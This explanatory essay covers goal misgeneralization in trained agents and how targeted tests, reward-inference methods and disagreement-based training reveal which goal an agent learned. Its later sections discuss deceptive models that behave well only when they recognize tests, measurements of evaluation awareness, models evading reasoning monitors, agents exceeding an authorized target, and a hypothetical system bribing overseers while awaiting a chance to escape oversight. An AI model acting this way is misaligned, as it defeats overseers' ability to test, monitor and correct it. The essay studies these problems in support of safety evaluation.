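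The order of training matters as well. When Brown and Young retrained their maze agents with a second object, the agents still valued features of the first, even when the second had none of them. This is unsurprising when the maze contains no distractor. If an agent learns to reach a red cross and then trains in mazes that contain only a black diamond, its preference for red doesn't reduce its reward. Agents that had trained on more features pursued more kinds of object in tests, so variety across stages broadened what they pursued instead of narrowing it to what the objects had in common.

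When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage also taught the agents less about the new feature. An agent that already pursues red things can reach a red diamond without learning much about diamonds. If an existing preference is enough to earn the reward in new situations, adding them late in training may therefore have less effect than including them from the start. To counter that preference, the new situations have to include something it wrongly leads the agent to pursue, such as a red object that earns no reward.

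### What the added levels reveal

Distinguishing levels also change what an observer can learn from the training record. Under the earlier figures, an agent that pursues the coin gets a moved coin 95% of the time, and one that runs right gets it half the time. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that the agent pursues the coin by 1.9, and ten successes in a row raise the observer's probability that it does from 30% to about 99.6%.

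Revealing a proxy can take far fewer levels than correcting it. Suppose the coin has been moved in 0.1% of two million plays. An agent that ignores coins will get about 1,000 of those 2,000 coins, and an agent that pursues them will get about 1,900. The difference is clear in those 2,000 plays, but it changes the average success rate over all plays by only 0.045 percentage points. Training might never remove so small a loss, and a designer who looked only at the average would not notice it.

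To see the difference, the designer has to look at the levels with moved coins separately, which again requires suspecting that the coin's position matters. Regret-based training could help here even when it fails to correct the agent, because it stores levels where the agent seems to fall short. A designer who looked through them might find that most have the coin away from the end, and so discover a proxy nobody had thought of. But if the regret estimates are as poor as those in Keys and Chests, those levels might never be stored.

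## Whether targeted tests can settle which goal was learned

A designer may discover a proxy by luck while looking through an agent's worst levels, but one who already suspects a proxy can check for it directly with a targeted test. Such a test puts the agent in a situation that never occurs in training and in which two candidate goals call for different actions. The simplest example is a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle.

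The second premise of the argument about identical behavior limits the evidence to what an agent did in training. Targeted tests add evidence from outside training, so they don't refute the argument. Once a test result is added, the same argument applies to the training and test behavior together. After any finite series of tests, some pair of policies will still agree in training and in every test but act differently somewhere else. How much this matters depends on whether training could plausibly have produced both.

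### A wall the agent can walk through

Moving the coin could not show whether the agent had learned to "move right" or "go to the wall", because it still finished at the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two goals by making the end wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there.

The critic, which estimates future reward, had given its highest estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. To find out why, the team calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate. The estimate was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

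The actor, which picks the moves, therefore seems to follow a different proxy from the critic. This is odd, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned to value the right thing.

The main candidates fare as follows:

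| Description of the agent | Ordinary levels | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | Fits | Does not fit | No further evidence |
| Goes to the end wall and stays there | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Goes as far right as it can | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Presses right and jumps over obstacles, with no goal | Fits | Fits | Fits |

To separate the last two descriptions, an experimenter would need a level where the agent has to go left before it can get farther right. An agent that plans to get as far right as possible would make the detour, and one that only presses right would get stuck. But the agent may never have learned to turn back in CoinRun's training levels, so one that got stuck might still be trying to get as far right as possible and lack the skill to do it.

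The case against the wall as the learned goal also assumes that an agent seeking the wall would have learned to stop there. In training, every successful run ended when the agent took the coin beside the wall, and the wall was solid, so the agent never had to stop by itself. An agent that headed for the wall but had never learned to stop would also have gone through it 114 times. Repeating the test can't remove this doubt. If such an agent and one with a different goal both always go through, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many passes are observed. The doubt hardly matters for predicting what the tested agent does at passable walls, though. If it stopped at more than 2.6% of them, the chance of 114 passes in a row would be below 5%.

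### Choosing environments

Langosco and colleagues devised their tests by hand. Amin and Singh ask how few tests an experimenter needs in order to learn an agent's whole reward function. Their agent has d states, each with its own reward, and they rescale the rewards so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In each experiment, the experimenter builds an environment on these states and sees what the agent would do in every one of them. If the experimenter can build any environment at all, the number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε is of order

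log(d/ε)

The method is a binary search, and its first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the d states and lets the agent choose, in each state, between staying and moving to the other state in the pair. The choice shows which of the two the agent values more. One environment can hold all d/2 pairs, so each experiment eliminates half of the candidates. With 100 states, about seven experiments find the best state and about seven more find the worst.

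In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the state's reward is 0.3. The agent will take a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, refuse one with a 25% chance, and take one with a 37.5% chance. The experimenter then knows that the reward lies between 0.25 and 0.375, and can keep halving the range. The experimenter can run this search for all the other states at once, so this stage takes only about seven experiments to find every reward to within 0.01. The two stages together take about 20 experiments for 100 states, and fewer than 50 for a million.

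Few experimenters have such power. Someone who builds mazes can add walls, but can't make a single step carry the agent from one corner to the opposite one. For these cases Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. Let K be the set of reward functions that fit everything the agent has done so far, and let Vol measure the size of a set. The next environment is the E that maximizes

min over R in K, and over π optimal for R in E, of [Vol(K) − Vol(K ∩ K(E, π))]

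The rule picks the available environment where the agent's behavior would eliminate the most of K in the worst case.

Here, an experiment never eliminates more candidates late in the series than it would have early. Because of these diminishing returns, Amin and Singh can prove that the greedy rule is nearly as good as the best possible plan, although greedy rules can fail in other problems when an early choice makes later ones less useful. If the best plan guarantees a reduction of V* with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of V* after n × ln(V*/ε) experiments. To come within 1% of V*, it needs a little under five times as many experiments as the best plan.

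They tried the rule on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. An observer who saw the agent in only one maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings the researchers found. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error averaged 0.27. After 25 mazes generated at random, it averaged 0.97, almost as large as the smaller reward. The greedy rule reached about the same error after only 16 mazes, even though the program compared just ten sampled mazes at each step.

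An observer who can't choose the situations gets a weaker guarantee. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an AI system that acts for a person and sees the right behavior only after it has made a significant mistake. If the same task recurs forever, the system may never learn the person's reward function, but it can simply copy what the person did the first time. If tasks vary, the system makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even when the tasks are chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, but this limit is reassuring only where a significant mistake is tolerable.

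### An optimal agent with one fixed reward

All of these results assume that the observed agent or person acts optimally and has the same reward function in every environment. A trained network may not meet either condition. Many of the maze agents that preferred a yellow gem to a red line also preferred a green line to the yellow gem, and the mouse trained with cheese near the corner pursued cheese less reliably elsewhere.

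Amin and Singh's guessing game would not detect such an agent. Each question falls inside the range that earlier answers left open, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. The method ends up giving every state a precise reward even if the agent has no stable goal. To detect the lack of a stable goal, an experimenter would have to repeat the questions in different surroundings and check whether the answers stay the same. The log(d/ε) figure excludes these extra experiments because its assumptions make them unnecessary.

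Another difficulty is deciding which states to distinguish. On a small grid, an experimenter can list every state and see what the agent would do in each. In CoinRun, each arrangement of platforms, monsters and coin is a different state, so the experimenter has to decide which differences could matter to the agent. Grouping together states that differ only in the coin's position assumes that the position doesn't matter to the agent, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

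### Letting models disagree

A program can help find the features that separate two goals. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to learn several solutions at once that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly by recognizing either the animal or the background. Testing it on a photograph of a cow in the desert would show which one it relies on.

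The method, called DivDis, needs a second collection of photographs, without labels, that includes some unusual combinations. The network has a shared body and two or more heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

errors on labeled data + λ₁ × mutual information on unlabeled data + λ₂ × imbalance of answers

The first term makes every head fit the training data. The second measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's, and the third discourages a head from giving almost every photograph the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

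Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the unlabeled photographs would disagree completely while relying on the same feature. The second term penalizes this, since one head's answers could then be predicted perfectly from the other's, and so pushes the heads toward different features. The program then ranks the unlabeled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree about them, a person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head with the most correct answers.

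Lee and colleagues tried this on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the photograph determined the correct label. When digits and photographs appeared in new combinations, methods that learn a single solution did no better than guessing. DivDis was right more than 75% of the time, and one label was enough to pick the better head.

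They also used photographs of birds in which the background always matched the kind of bird in training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy. Training two separate networks and picking the better one gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. Retraining with a new seed is therefore a poor way to look for a missed alternative when the inductive bias is strong. But DivDis reached only 55% on the hardest group in a collection of celebrity portraits.

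Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE to produce the two candidate rewards for their coin-seeking agent. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. It mostly went right, and it saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced one reward function for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the coin, which supplied one bit of information.

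The team also trained a "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without a human choosing between them. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 71.70% for the agent that had the extra bit and 59.13% for the standard agent. Averaging the functions therefore gave about half the improvement that the extra bit did.

Both methods help designers say which goal they meant and then train for it. Neither identifies the goal an existing agent has learned, but each can produce tests for that agent. For example, a designer could put the standard CoinRun agent in the situations where ACE's two reward functions differ most and see which function its behavior fits.

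The methods still need data from outside the training distribution. If all the unlabeled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background will label every photograph the same way. In ACE's case, someone supplied the outside data by moving the coins to new places in the levels.

Shah and colleagues discuss a more cautious way to use disagreement. A system keeps every function that fits its training data and defers to people whenever the functions conflict. This would catch a conflict during use, without a test beforehand. But if the system requires all the functions to agree, it may defer too often to be useful. If it weighs them by how plausible they seem, its decisions depend heavily on the prior.

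### How a test can mislead

A test separates only the goals that its designer, or the program that generates it, accounts for. The maze test with a yellow gem and a red line compared color with shape but left out how a computer stores colors. That factor became apparent only when other researchers tried a green line.

A test can also change more than its designer intends. A level with the coin in the middle has a bare wall at its end, which the agent never saw in training. If the agent hesitates there, the missing coin may have confused it. It would help to add a control that makes the incidental change without setting the goals against each other. For the passable wall, the designer could leave the coin in its usual place and check that the agent still plays normally. For the colored lines, the control is to use more than one color.

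Passing even a well-designed test gives limited assurance, and the calculation is the same as for fresh CoinRun levels. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 300 independent tests in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a tester who sees 300 passes can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. A rate of 0.5% is still quite possible, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 tests 22% of the time, yet it would fail about 5,000 times in a million tasks. As a rule of thumb, if an agent passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 3/n. To be equally confident that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

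The limit also depends on how the tester picked the situations. If all 300 tests are rewordings of one scenario, they may provide little more evidence than one test would. As with ordinary CoinRun levels, the limit applies only to situations drawn the same way as the tests.

Developers of language models face the same limits. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

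### The intended model and the deceptive model

The CoinRun agent had no reason to treat a test differently from any other level. Shah and colleagues describe a harder case with two hypothetical AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The intended model performs its task as its designers want. The deceptive model pursues some other goal, but knows that people may shut it down before it achieves that goal if it acts badly. The two behave identically in training, even if the reward is faultless.

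Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes software and wants people to click "merge" on the code it submits, an example they call quite implausible in its details. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later the system discovers other methods, such as bribery, and learns that its overseers would shut it down if they noticed it using them. It therefore keeps writing useful code until it can use the other methods unnoticed.

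This undermines the usual method of building a targeted test, which is to find a situation where the two goals call for different actions. Wherever the deceptive model expects scrutiny, the risk of a shutdown gives it a reason to do what the intended model would do. The two goals then call for the same action, even in a situation designed to separate them.

How much evidence a clean record provides depends on how well the deceptive model recognizes tests. Let q be the probability that it recognizes a given test, and b the probability that it misbehaves in a test it doesn't recognize. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing n of them is

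[1 − (1 − q)b]ⁿ

Suppose b is 50% and an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive. If q is 90%, a deceptive model has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests, and seeing the model pass them all lowers the observer's probability from 10% to about 0.07%. If q is 99.9%, a deceptive model has a 95% chance of passing all 100, and the observer's probability falls only to about 9.6%. Tests can therefore remain useful against a model that recognizes most of them, but they provide very little evidence if it recognizes nearly all of them.

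The independence assumption is generous, because a model that recognizes one test in a benchmark may recognize all of them by their shared format. A deceptive model could also behave well whenever it suspects a test. It would then pass more tests but would have to behave well in much of its real work too.

### Measurements of recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models. They showed each model records of evaluations and of real use, asked it up to five questions about where each record came from, and averaged the answers into a score. The records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, included chats and coding sessions.

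The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks on an earlier benchmark, published in 2025, but it used different records.

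These figures depend on which questions the researchers ask and which records they show. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. For records of real use, the model that had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge model found records with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. A model may therefore respond partly to the style of the replies and partly to signs of a test.

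Li and colleagues think direct questions give an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Their benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognize tests, and a model that learned the intended goal might recognize every test and still behave the same way everywhere.

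Another kind of evidence comes from what models write while they work. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower bounds on how often the models recognized tests, because a model can recognize a test without writing about it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test.

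OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. It considers such reasoning harmless in itself, but says a model needs it to evade monitoring or safety training. It also warns that models may stop writing this reasoning in readable form as training continues.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of this problem. According to the news site Transformer, the model wrote about being in an evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although it generally wrote out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. In terms of Bayes' rule, Apollo judged the likelihood ratio to be too close to 1 to shift the odds much.

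OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that the company's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Some of that improvement may be real, but the same result could occur if the model recognized more of the simulations and behaved no better in real work.

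Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a test because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A failure in an obviously artificial test is therefore weaker evidence of a bad goal than it looks.

### Realistic tests and internal evidence

Testing can still be useful, because a deceptive model can adjust its behavior only to differences it can detect. If tests looked exactly like real work, the model could not save its misbehavior for real work. Its failure rate in the tests would then estimate its failure rate in use, and the 3/n rule would apply again.

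Developers have started to build tests from real use. Li and colleagues describe a method, published by OpenAI researchers in 2025, that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has a new model write another. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of misaligned behavior based on simulations of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because these tests don't use invented scenarios, they avoid much of what makes an ordinary benchmark recognizable as a test.

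Test conversations adapted from real ones may still contain traces of their origin. Li and colleagues had models rewrite between zero and nine messages at the end of real conversations, then judge the results. The identity of the model that wrote the original replies still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as the models rewrote more. Replacing the last few replies therefore leaves detectable signs of an earlier author, though this doesn't mean that the models recognized the conversations as tests.

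Misbehavior that depends on a rare opportunity is harder to test for. Suppose a deceptive model would act only if it had a real chance to escape oversight, and such an opportunity comes up once in a million tasks. A sample of 300 realistic tests would include one about 0.03% of the time. Testers can stage the opportunity, but they can't let the model escape, so the test has to differ from a real opportunity in some way that a capable model might notice. Realistic tests are therefore better at measuring common misbehavior than at detecting a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

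Examining a model's internals could help detect one that is waiting to act on its plans. Shah and colleagues observe that a deceptive model must know that its designers would object to its plans, or it would have no reason to hide them. Researchers might find this knowledge inside the network even while the model behaves well.

Li and colleagues report that the 2025 study of probing and steering used a simple linear formula to recover evaluation awareness from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Other groups have strengthened or suppressed signals of evaluation awareness and found that safety-relevant behavior changed. A developer could therefore run the same test twice, once normally and once with the signal suppressed, and compare the results. The intended model should act the same both times, while a deceptive model that had relied on recognizing the test might not.

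A change in behavior could have another cause, because suppressing activations can also damage a model's other abilities. Unchanged behavior would be weak evidence if the model had another way to recognize the test. Outside evaluators usually can't make the comparison on closed models, because only the developer can see the activations. Shah and colleagues add that selecting models by what interpretability tools reveal could produce a model that deceives those tools.
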